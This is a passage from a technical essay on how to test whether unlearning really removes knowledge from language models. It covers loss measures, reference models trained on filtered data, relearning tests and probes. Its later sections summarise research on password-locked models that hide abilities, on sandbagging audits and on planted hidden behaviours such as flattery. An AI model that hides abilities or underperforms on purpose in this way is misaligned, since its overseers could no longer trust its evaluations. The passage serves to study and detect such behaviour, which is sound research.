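Gao and colleagues proposed making small differences in loss easier to judge by expressing them in terms of training compute. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. The resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction still scored well on the usual measure, avoiding 98.2 percent of the very large increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero.

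Both figures can be true because zeroing a layer is such a low standard. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8 percent would be 0.18 nats, and developers pay a great deal to reduce loss by that much. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats and loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss only 0.24 nats higher. A rise of 0.02 nats, or 1 percent, would be equivalent to losing 18 percent of the compute.

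The conversion therefore helps with damage that is spread over all text. A developer who would have dismissed a loss increase of 0.02 nats may reconsider after learning that it cancels the benefit of nearly a fifth of the training compute. Because developers know what compute costs, the conversion can also give them a reason for choosing a particular margin, which EMA would want.

Converting the loss to compute does not correct for dilution. On the same curve, the 0.0003 nats from losing virology equal 0.3 percent of the compute. A model trained with 0.3 percent less compute would be very slightly worse at everything, whereas the edited model has lost virology. Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in one Llama model with random noise of the same size, perplexity was the same, but the model lost 3.1 times as much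 accuracy on trivia as it had with the rounding error.

A model trained with a tenth of the compute may still do most of what the larger one does, so "10 percent of the compute" doesn't mean the ablated model has lost 90 percent of its abilities. The calculation also needs the losses of smaller models from the same family on the same text, which an outside tester seldom has.

### Items that stay in the forget set

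The average hides a few large rises in loss on retained text, and it can also hide items in the forget set whose loss did not rise at all. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.3 nats per token on each of 100 items to be forgotten, which is a probability of about 0.74 for a typical token. After unlearning, 90 items have a loss of 12 and ten are still at 0.3, while a reference model that was never trained on these items has a loss of 2.5 on each.

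| Summary of the forget set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.3 | 10.83 |
| Median loss | 0.3 | 12 |
| 5th percentile | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Items below the reference model's loss | 100 | 10 |

The mean loss is more than four times the reference model's, but the edited model can still recite ten of the items. Raising the loss on the other 90 further would increase the mean without changing the loss on those ten. Gradient ascent can easily do this because the loss has no upper limit.

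TOFU's forget quality compares whole distributions, but it can also miss a small share of questions that unlearning left untouched. If 90 percent of the questions matched the reference model exactly and 10 percent were untouched, the distance D could be at most 0.10. The model would pass comfortably with 40 or 200 questions and narrowly fail with 400.

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025, first released in December 2024) looked for groups of items that unlearning leaves exposed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 Enron emails and unlearned 100 of them. In the full collection, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once, so a randomly drawn forget set will rarely contain a rare area code. Wei, Li and colleagues compared a random set with the same emails with only the area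 code changed to 484, and with real emails containing the rarest codes.

They measured leakage with an attacker who guesses from the model's loss whether an email was in the training data. The leakage score, ideally zero, is the attacker's AUROC on the unlearned model minus the AUROC on a model retrained without the emails, divided by the AUROC on the retrained model.

| Leakage in GPT-2 | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Emails with rare area codes |
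|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

In most cases across the experiments, the rare groups leaked at least 20 percent more. A test that used random emails would therefore be unreliable for someone with an unusual phone number.

The table gives less support to the idea that rare data are harder to unlearn. Most of the gap existed before unlearning, because the model had memorized the rare numbers more strongly. Gradient ascent removed 53 percent of the leakage for random emails, 51 percent for the altered ones and 63 percent for those with rare codes. In Llama 2, gradient ascent overshot the retrained model, and the random emails were the furthest from it. The case for testing rare groups separately holds either way, because the remaining leakage is what matters to the person in the email.

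Later work found the opposite pattern for facts. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some shown ten times as often as others. Unlearning cut accuracy on direct questions below 20 percent for both groups. When the smallest model completed biographies instead, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the people it had seen often. Frequent facts were also harder to unlearn from OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data.

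Wei and colleagues test whether a particular record was in the training data, whereas Krishnan and colleagues test whether a fact can still be extracted from the model. A common area code is weak evidence in the first test because it also appears thousands of times in the retrained model's training data. Developers should therefore check the rare records most carefully when removing private data, and the knowledge repeated most in the training data when removing dangerous knowledge.

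Forgetting also tends to be limited to the forget set. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), performance on memorized items left out of the unlearning request fell only as much as performance on the retain set. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compared forget sets with other texts closely related in meaning, using three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods. None of its seven measures gave consistent results on both. The loss may therefore well be low on items outside the forget set even when it is high on every item inside it.

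A high loss on an item doesn't prove that the model has lost the information either. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, raising the loss from 0.02 to 2.8 nats, but the model still revealed private details in different wording.

### Using loss without relying on one average

Loss is still a useful measure. A developer can compute it on millions of tokens just by running the model, including on kinds of text for which nobody has written questions. It is also continuous, and comparing both models token by token keeps the noise low. Loss is good at ranking similar edits, too. In the study by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more trivia accuracy in 33 of 34 pairs. But the damage in that study resembled random noise, while unlearning is meant to damage knowledge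 of one subject, so the ranking may not hold for unlearning.

Loss works well as an early filter. Farrell and colleagues found that 3 to 5 percent of candidate features greatly increased the loss without removing any more knowledge, so they could discard these features before running any benchmark.

The simplest remedy for dilution is to report loss by domain, with a margin for each. For an edit aimed at virology, the domains should include virology, immunology and general biology. The tester can make the measure more sensitive by scoring only the words that carry the facts. Wei and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the worst of their three groups, but when there are many groups, the worst one looks bad partly by chance. Among 57 undamaged domains with equal noise, the largest apparent rise in loss would typically be about 2.3 standard errors. The developer can retest the worst domain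 on fresh text, or require every domain to meet its margin.

Quantiles help when nobody knows which domain to suspect. The tester sorts all tokens by how much their loss rose and looks at the largest rises. The threshold must be well above the 99th percentile, which would miss damage to one token in 10,000. Loss on some tokens will rise sharply after any disturbance, so the tester should also make an edit of the same size in a random direction and compare the results. If the tokens with the largest rises are spread across many topics for the random edit but are mostly about viruses for the real one, the tester has found that the real edit damaged the model's predictions on text about viruses.

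On the forget set, the developer should count the items on which the edited model still has a lower loss than the reference model. If the set is a list of records that people asked to have deleted, this count is the exact number of failures. If the items are a sample from a larger subject, even a count of zero leaves some doubt. With 100 independent items, the 95 percent interval for the share of the subject that remains would still extend to 3.6 percent.

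Task scores are still necessary, because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, not whether it can answer a question. Sathyanarayanan and Xu recommend reporting both perplexity and results from a test that depends heavily on factual knowledge. For the biology edits, that test should include harmless biology.

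## Models trained without the hazardous knowledge

Before a developer can count the items on which an edited model still beats a reference model, somebody has to train the reference. For hazardous biology, unlike for TOFU, this requires repeating pretraining without the hazardous documents. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. Most unlearning researchers can't afford to repeat it, so they compare the unlearned model with the original and with guessing, and assume that a model without the knowledge would guess.

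### The share removed

In a three-arm test, the tester gives the same questions to the original model, the unlearned model and a never-trained reference model. The three scores give the share of the ability that the unlearning removed:

share removed = (original − unlearned) / (original − never-trained)

Suppose the original model scores 60 percent on hazardous questions, the unlearned model 27 percent, and the reference model, trained without the hazardous knowledge, 26 percent. Unlearning has closed 33 of the 34 points between the original and the reference, or 97 percent. The tester then gives all three models the same further training on related text, and they score 60, 52 and 31 percent. The unlearned model is now 8 points below the original and the reference is 29 points below, so unlearning has closed 28 percent of the gap.

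The reference gained 5 points, roughly what this much training can teach a model that starts without the knowledge. The unlearned model gained 25. The simplest explanation for the extra 20 points is a residual ability, knowledge that was still in the weights. Without the reference, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from that knowledge and how much from the further training. If the reference had risen to 50 instead of 31, the unlearned model's score of 52 would have meant that the unlearning had removed 80 percent of the ability and the further training had taught most of it again.

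Claiming that unlearning removed the knowledge also requires an equivalence test, which must show that the unlearned model's score differs from the never-trained model's by less than the declared margin in either direction. The example gives these results for 1,000 questions with independent answers.

| | Original | Unlearned | Never trained | Share removed | 95% interval, unlearned minus never trained |
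|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60 | 27 | 26 | 97% | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| After the same further training | 60 | 52 | 31 | 28% | 16.8 to 25.2 |

With a margin of 5 points, the unlearned model passes before the further training and fails badly after it. That margin would let the unlearned model keep about a seventh of the original's 34-point lead, which may be too much for weapons knowledge. A smaller margin is hard to test. Two models that are both close to guessing agree on few answers, so pairing their answers hardly helps. The 1,273 biology questions in WMDP are enough to test a margin of about 5.6 points by the equivalence formula, and a margin of 2 points would need about 10,000.

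The original model must also outscore the reference model by much more than the margin. Otherwise the test lacks assay sensitivity, meaning it cannot distinguish effective removal from ineffective removal. If the original scored 30 and the reference 26, a one-point change in the edited model's score would change the share of that lead removed by 25 percentage points.

The formula works on any measure with scores for the original model, the unlearned model and a model never trained on the material. In the image classifiers that Habbati and colleagues tested, SalUn removed 2 percent of the forgotten class's prototype recovery on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. The share removed can't be calculated for RMU on Zephyr, because nobody has trained a Zephyr without the hazardous papers, but it can be estimated by assuming a reference score. RMU lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 63.7 to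 31.2 percent. If the reference is the 25 percent expected from guessing, RMU removed 84 percent. If a never-trained Zephyr would have scored 35 percent, the share is 113 percent, meaning RMU lowered the score below the reference.

### Filtering the training data

A score of 35 is plausible. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. To find those documents, they used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of the terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small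 classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Even their most compute-intensive filtering pipeline used less than 1 percent of the training compute.

The models were tested on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The multiple-choice version leaves out every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the cloze version, the model never sees the options together, and the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer.

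| Percent correct | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice (868 questions) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, cloze (1,076 questions) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

The filtered models still got about 35 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, 10 points above guessing. This may be due to general biology knowledge, clues in the answer options, or hazardous text that got past the filter. They did no better than chance on the cloze version, so the right target score for unlearning depends on the test.

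O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction. This lowered the multiple-choice score further than filtering did. The right target is the score of the filtered model, which was never trained on the hazardous text, so circuit breaking went too far, even though the usual standard counts a lower score as better.

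The cloze version is the better test of removal. The unfiltered model scores 11.9 points higher than the strongly filtered one on that version, with a 95 percent interval of 8.0 to 15.8 if the answers are independent. On the multiple-choice version, the difference is 7.6 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 12.2. Under the FDA's rule, the margin can't exceed the reliably shown effect, which is 3.0 points on the multiple-choice questions, so a 5-point margin would be too large there.

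Filtering has to meet the same standard for retained abilities as unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities. The weak filter lowered MMLU by 0.1 points and would pass with a 2-point margin, but the strong filter lowered it by 1.7, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.9 that extends past that margin. The four subjects they set aside as related to biology make up only about 5 percent of MMLU, so they can't explain the whole loss, though chance in training might. LAMBADA rose by 7 points with the weak filter for no obvious reason, which shows how much two training runs can differ.

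The researchers then trained the models further on the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was more informative, because it quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. Since the filtered models learned no hazardous biology from that text, the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge already.

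Testers can also use the filtered models to catch false positives. When the researchers searched for small changes to the activations that would produce correct answers, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose too, though their cloze scores did not. A tester who ran this search only on an unlearned model could have mistaken the rise for a sign of residual knowledge.

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. When the relevant passage came with the question, the filtered models answered well, but the circuit-breaking models did not. A developer may prefer a model that can't use a hazardous passage, but such a model isn't equivalent to one that lacks the knowledge. No model withstood both the further training and the added passage.

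Filtering the training data seems to produce a good reference model for knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but a poor one for behavior. Models trained on text without toxic content have sometimes been easier to push into harmful answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such tendencies can emerge without precise knowledge. A reference model that never learned to flatter, for example, would be hard to make.

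A reference model now exists for biology. The researchers released their filtered and unfiltered models, so a developer can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and use a filtered one as the third arm, without any pretraining. This tests the method rather than the developer's own model, so it relies on the constancy assumption that the method affects a stronger model the same way it affects this fairly weak 6.9-billion-parameter one.

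The quality of the filter also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they dropped whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. A reference model made by dropping documents may therefore still contain a fair amount of the hazardous knowledge, which makes unlearning look more effective than it is. In the example above, a reference that scored 40 after further training instead of 31 would raise the calculated share removed from 28 to 40 percent.

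### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Every hazardous document that a filter misses teaches the model something. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit this with selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of changes to the weights that training computes from an example. They reserve a small part of each layer for the topic to be removed and handle documents according to their label:

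- Documents labeled as the forget topic change only the reserved weights. The training program sets the gradient for all other weights to zero.
- For documents labeled as safe, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Documents without a clear label train the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method works on mislabeled text because a model that already processes a topic mainly in the reserved weights tends to store more of it there. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent had leaked. A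 filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is tiny.

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Gradient masking led to a higher loss on biology than either filter did. On the related sciences, its loss lay between those of the two filters. On general subjects, its loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained normally on everything, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the compute. A token-by-token analysis showed that the loss had risen broadly across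 biology, so the high average did not come from a few extreme tokens.

The researchers then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology text matched that of the model trained on all the data.

| | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens | Relative to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
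| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

RMU's model relearned biology seven times as fast as a model that was never trained on it. The small differences lower in the table mean less. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the researchers may have measured only every 25 steps. If so, the weak filter is just one measurement behind gradient masking. Gradient masking's lead may also come from slightly lower general ability. Late in relearning, the gradient-masked model's curve met that of a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its performance on general text.

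*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, which the developer can switch on or off. In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off predicted that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61 percent of its training, compared with 65 percent for a separate model trained on filtered data. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering. With a small, fixed amount of further training, the removed subjects came back about as slowly as in filtered models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related idea to unwanted behavior in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

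A single pretraining run of such a model could provide two of the models compared in a test, the original with the module on and the reference with it off. But the whole model was trained on the hazardous text, so a developer would first have to check the module-off version against a model trained on properly filtered data.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Further training is a flawed test because it can teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining an unlearned model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and testing it on the remaining fifth. The facts have to be independent, as with the dates of unrelated events, which don't help determine whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model's accuracy on the held-out dates recovers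 anyway, the retraining can't have supplied them and must have undone something that kept the model from using information it still had.

They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts were dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without questions that draw on the same information. They summed up the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's held-out accuracy / original model's held-out accuracy, both after retraining

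For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method when the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities.

The recovery rate has no third arm and can't fall to zero on multiple-choice questions. With the scores used earlier, a model that had lost all the hazardous knowledge would score 31 against the original's 60, which is a recovery rate of 52 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that 25 percent of the knowledge had been removed. The conclusion about pretrained knowledge still holds, because little of that knowledge was gone.

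Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never learned the facts on one dataset, a list of invented people and their birth years. After training on four fifths of the list, it scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, close to guessing. For models that had first learned the list through fine-tuning, two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, so accuracy after retraining was also below 35 percent. With 314 answers, the uncertainty is up to 5.5 percentage points. These two methods may therefore have removed nearly all of the fine-tuned facts, although they had mostly hidden the pretrained ones. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so it may make a method look more thorough than it would be on real knowledge.

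If the held-out facts come back after retraining, they were still in the weights. Failure to recover them is weaker evidence that they were removed, because the unlearning may have hidden each fact separately, so that recovering some does nothing for the rest. Retraining did recover the hidden facts in a model that the researchers had built to hide some people's birthdays and not others', but they don't know how far that result carries over. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practice on one part helps with every other part, so the only control is a model that was never trained on the skill.

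### Relearning speed and what it is relative to

Critics of relearning tests can object that a network will learn anything with enough training, and the evidence supports them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that no unlearning method it tested could stop a model from relearning WMDP's biology material once the researchers had tried enough training settings. Models trained on filtered data learn the material too, so an unlearned model's ability to relearn it is no evidence that the model kept that knowledge.

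The reply is that relearning speed should be judged relative to the reference model's. Deeb and Roger objected in 2024 that relearning time had no reliable baseline, and two later studies show why it needs one. The strictly filtered model of Shilov and colleagues took 92 million tokens to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model with a billion parameters took 0.10 million. The studies used different models, subjects and texts, and the raw token counts don't show whether either number is high.

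The relative speed of relearning depends on the reference model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the RMU version relearned medicine with two thirds of the tokens needed by a model trained without the medical documents, but only a thirteenth of those needed by a model trained without the medical tokens. Before retraining, the RMU model had a much higher loss than the filtered models, so that loss did not indicate how quickly it would relearn.

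The result also depends on how the tester summarizes the relearning curve. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) add up the excess error over the whole curve instead of counting the steps to a threshold. Suppose an unlearned model's excess error is 8, 1 and 0 at successive checks, and a never-trained model's is 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0. The unlearned model catches up in half the time, yet its total is 9, compared with 8.5 for the never-trained model, because it started out so badly damaged. Tran and Woo treat a larger total as better, but to support a claim of removal, the total should match the never-trained model's, and the tester should also look at the curve.

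A more serious difficulty is that a model can relearn more slowly than one that never had the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and also took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Their billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, the factor was 3. A model trained with filtering alone already lacks the knowledge, so the extra delay must come from added resistance to learning. A model that kept part of its knowledge could have enough of this resistance to offset it and relearn at the same speed as the reference. The equivalence test on speed should therefore be two-sided, and passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

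In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. A model's weights can be changed without changing its outputs, and some versions learn faster than others. When they changed the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models like this, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could vanish or reverse. Their conclusion seems too strong, since their runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps. The filtered model also finished somewhat lower on held-out questions than the unfiltered model in its original form, although three runs per model are too few to be sure. But they have shown that how fast a model learns depends partly on how its weights are arranged, which is unrelated to what it knows.

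The reply therefore holds in a weaker form. If a model relearns much faster than the reference, that is good evidence that it kept some of the ability, especially if the tester looked for the fastest training settings for each model separately, as Rathi and Radford did, and also Glarou and Jaggi. But relearning at the reference's speed is weak evidence that the ability was removed. Scores on held-out facts are more reliable evidence than speed, because rearranging the weights can delay the recovery of a fact but can't put the fact into the model.

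For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the absolute amount of effort needed for relearning still matters, so added resistance is useful even if it doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not much, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think collecting good specialist text would be harder.

### Evidence from inside the model

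Some researchers look for residual ability in the activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes still worked after all the main unlearning methods, on TOFU and on a benchmark of news and Harry Potter material. The researchers then split what the original model's activations reveal about this into two parts:

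information in the original = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is the information that the original and unlearned models share, and unlearned knowledge is the information that only the original has. If the original's activations carry 0.9 bits and the two models share 0.65, unlearning removed 0.25 bits. In experiments, attempts to reconstruct forgotten text were more successful when there was more residual knowledge, so the measure does track knowledge that the model retains.

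However, its definition doesn't include a comparison with a model never trained on the material. Rathi and Radford found that probes could tell medical from other text almost as well in models trained without medical text as in unfiltered ones, so a model can recognize a subject it knows nothing about. In the example, if the original model shared 0.6 bits with a never-trained model, only 0.05 of the 0.65 bits would be left to explain. Computing the same quantity for a retrained model would show how much is left, and would take little compute on TOFU.

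Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, included the third arm, models trained without the target knowledge, but for image classifiers. They trained ten classifiers without the forgotten class and measured how similar each unlearned model's activations were to those of the ten. An eleventh classifier, retrained the same way, served as a control that should pass the test. The last column of the table applies the share-removed formula to similarity.

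| | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Share of the way to the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 0% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 0.800 | 100% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 21% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 10% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | −29% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | −224% |

All four unlearning methods match the control's accuracy perfectly, but two of them produce models that are internally less like a retrained model than the original was. This mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge remains. Amnesiac's activations differ so much from those of the retrained models that damage or wholesale rearrangement is at least as likely an explanation. Relearning tests can help distinguish between these explanations, and Yong and colleagues report that the mismatched models did recover the forgotten class faster.

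Their decision rule sensibly includes an inconclusive category. They report a mismatch if a model falls outside the range of the retrained models in at least 95 percent of resamplings, no sign of a mismatch if it does so in at most 5 percent, and an inconclusive result otherwise. They add that finding no sign of a mismatch doesn't certify forgetting. The rule would need a margin to do that.

Certified unlearning allows outcomes to differ from those of retraining by a set margin. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that adds a small allowance, δ, to the e^ε limit that Ribero and colleagues used, and applies the resulting limit in both directions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, an outcome that occurs 20 percent of the time after retraining must occur between about 17 and 23 percent of the time after unlearning.

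Even a model that meets this standard can differ from a retrained one on particular inputs. Hsu and colleagues altered forgotten pictures too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7 percent of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10, they found residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned model was more likely than the retrained one to recognize the altered versions. The equivalent for a language model would be a hazardous question with a few words changed, and all three models should be tested on such questions too.

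## Models built with a known hidden ability

A tester might reword the hazardous questions, retrain the unlearned model, probe its activations and still find no residual ability. This is evidence that the ability was removed only if the same tests would have detected it had it been there. A laboratory that tests tap water for lead checks its method by also testing a sample with a known amount of lead added. If the instrument reads zero on that sample too, a zero for the tap water doesn't show that the water is free of lead.

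The sample with added lead is a positive control. For a language model, the positive control is another model in which researchers have planted a hidden ability, so the tester knows there is something to find. The negative control is a model without the ability, such as the never-trained reference. A placebo group provides a similar check in a drug trial, and the EMA advises against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group when assay sensitivity is already in doubt.

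### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that do a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. They measured the full ability by supplying the password, then checked how much of it a tester without the password could recover.

They tried two ways of drawing the ability out. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the tester has no good answers but can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning.

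| Task | Problems in the dataset | Recovery from good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Most of the ability, often from one example |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Most of the ability, often from one example |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Fast at first, but levels off well below the full ability |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Most of the ability, from a few hundred examples |

One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. MMLU may need more examples because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a full solution.

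The failures matter more to someone testing an unlearned model. Recovery probably leveled off on code mistakes because the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Examples from a closely related strong model restored nearly all of the lost performance, but a real tester wouldn't have those. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, surpassed it but often performed far worse than they did with the password. A tester with poor examples could therefore conclude that an ability was gone when most of it remained.

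Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on both coding tasks, but only when the locked model already gave enough right answers for training to reinforce. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was very weak, and it failed on models that wrote random text. RMU can leave a model writing gibberish on hazardous questions, so reinforcement learning alone would be a poor test of whether such a model still has the ability.

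### How often tests find what researchers planted

Dorna and colleagues compared 12 unlearning measures on TOFU models, half trained on the facts to be forgotten (positive controls) and half not (negative controls). The truth ratio distinguished the two groups best. The weakest measure, the probability of a paraphrased answer, correctly ranked only 71 percent of pairs with one model from each group (an AUROC of 0.71), even though none of the models had undergone unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same check to models that also process images.

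Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 measures in this way and got AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.97. The best was their own. They run the original model on a forgotten fact, replace its activations at one layer with those of the never-trained model, and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations:

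score at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the never-trained model's activations

If the two falls are 0.5 and 2.0 nats, the score is 0.25, so unlearning removed a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. This is the share-removed formula applied inside the network. The overall score gives more weight to layers that hold more of the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also tested models trained on only part of the forget set. Models trained without a tenth of it scored 0.10 to 0.15, and models trained without half of it scored 0.46 to 0.50. These results are better evidence for the measure than its small lead over the truth ratio, which could easily be chance with 30 models in each group.

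Detection rates are much lower when researchers have made the planted trait hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or inventing citations, in each of 56 models that rarely admit to them. A language-model agent investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses per run. It identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation. With an extra tool, the rate ranged from 22.3 to 58.0 percent, depending on the tool.

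The rates behind these averages vary widely between behaviors. The agent with ordinary conversation detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but undue deference to users in only 17. With summaries from an automated auditing program, the counts were 37 for animal welfare and 41 for deference. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular test and kind of behavior. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so these rates don't measure false alarms.

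In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two models with hidden abilities and three harmless models without them, and a second team had to tell them apart. The first team had to verify each hidden ability by showing that a password raised the model's score on some task by at least 10 points, and the gain had to be significant on a McNemar test with 100 samples. The harmless models could score at most 5 points below the models they came from. Taylor and colleagues needed this limit because nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has truly lost an ability, which is what a developer claims after unlearning.

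The second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified one correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two with hidden abilities. After another 80 hours in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

The most useful technique was training on a single correct example, which exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on the other model's hidden skill, a set of hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it later, the score rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of a gain after training is therefore a poor measure of how much ability was hidden. Harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and several learned to play tic-tac-toe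 almost perfectly because the opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning game.

Training a model on one task didn't reliably expose an ability hidden only on another task. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on examples from a subject that wasn't locked was not very effective at recovering the locked abilities. A tester looking for leftover virology knowledge should therefore include virology in the retraining.

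### The detection limit

Suppose a test flags 18 of 20 planted models. Its sensitivity, the share of models with the ability that it flags, is about 90 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5 percent of never-trained models. If p is the probability before the test that a new model has the ability, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

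p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × 0.95]

| Probability before the test | After a clean result, sensitivity 68% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 57% | 30% | 4% |

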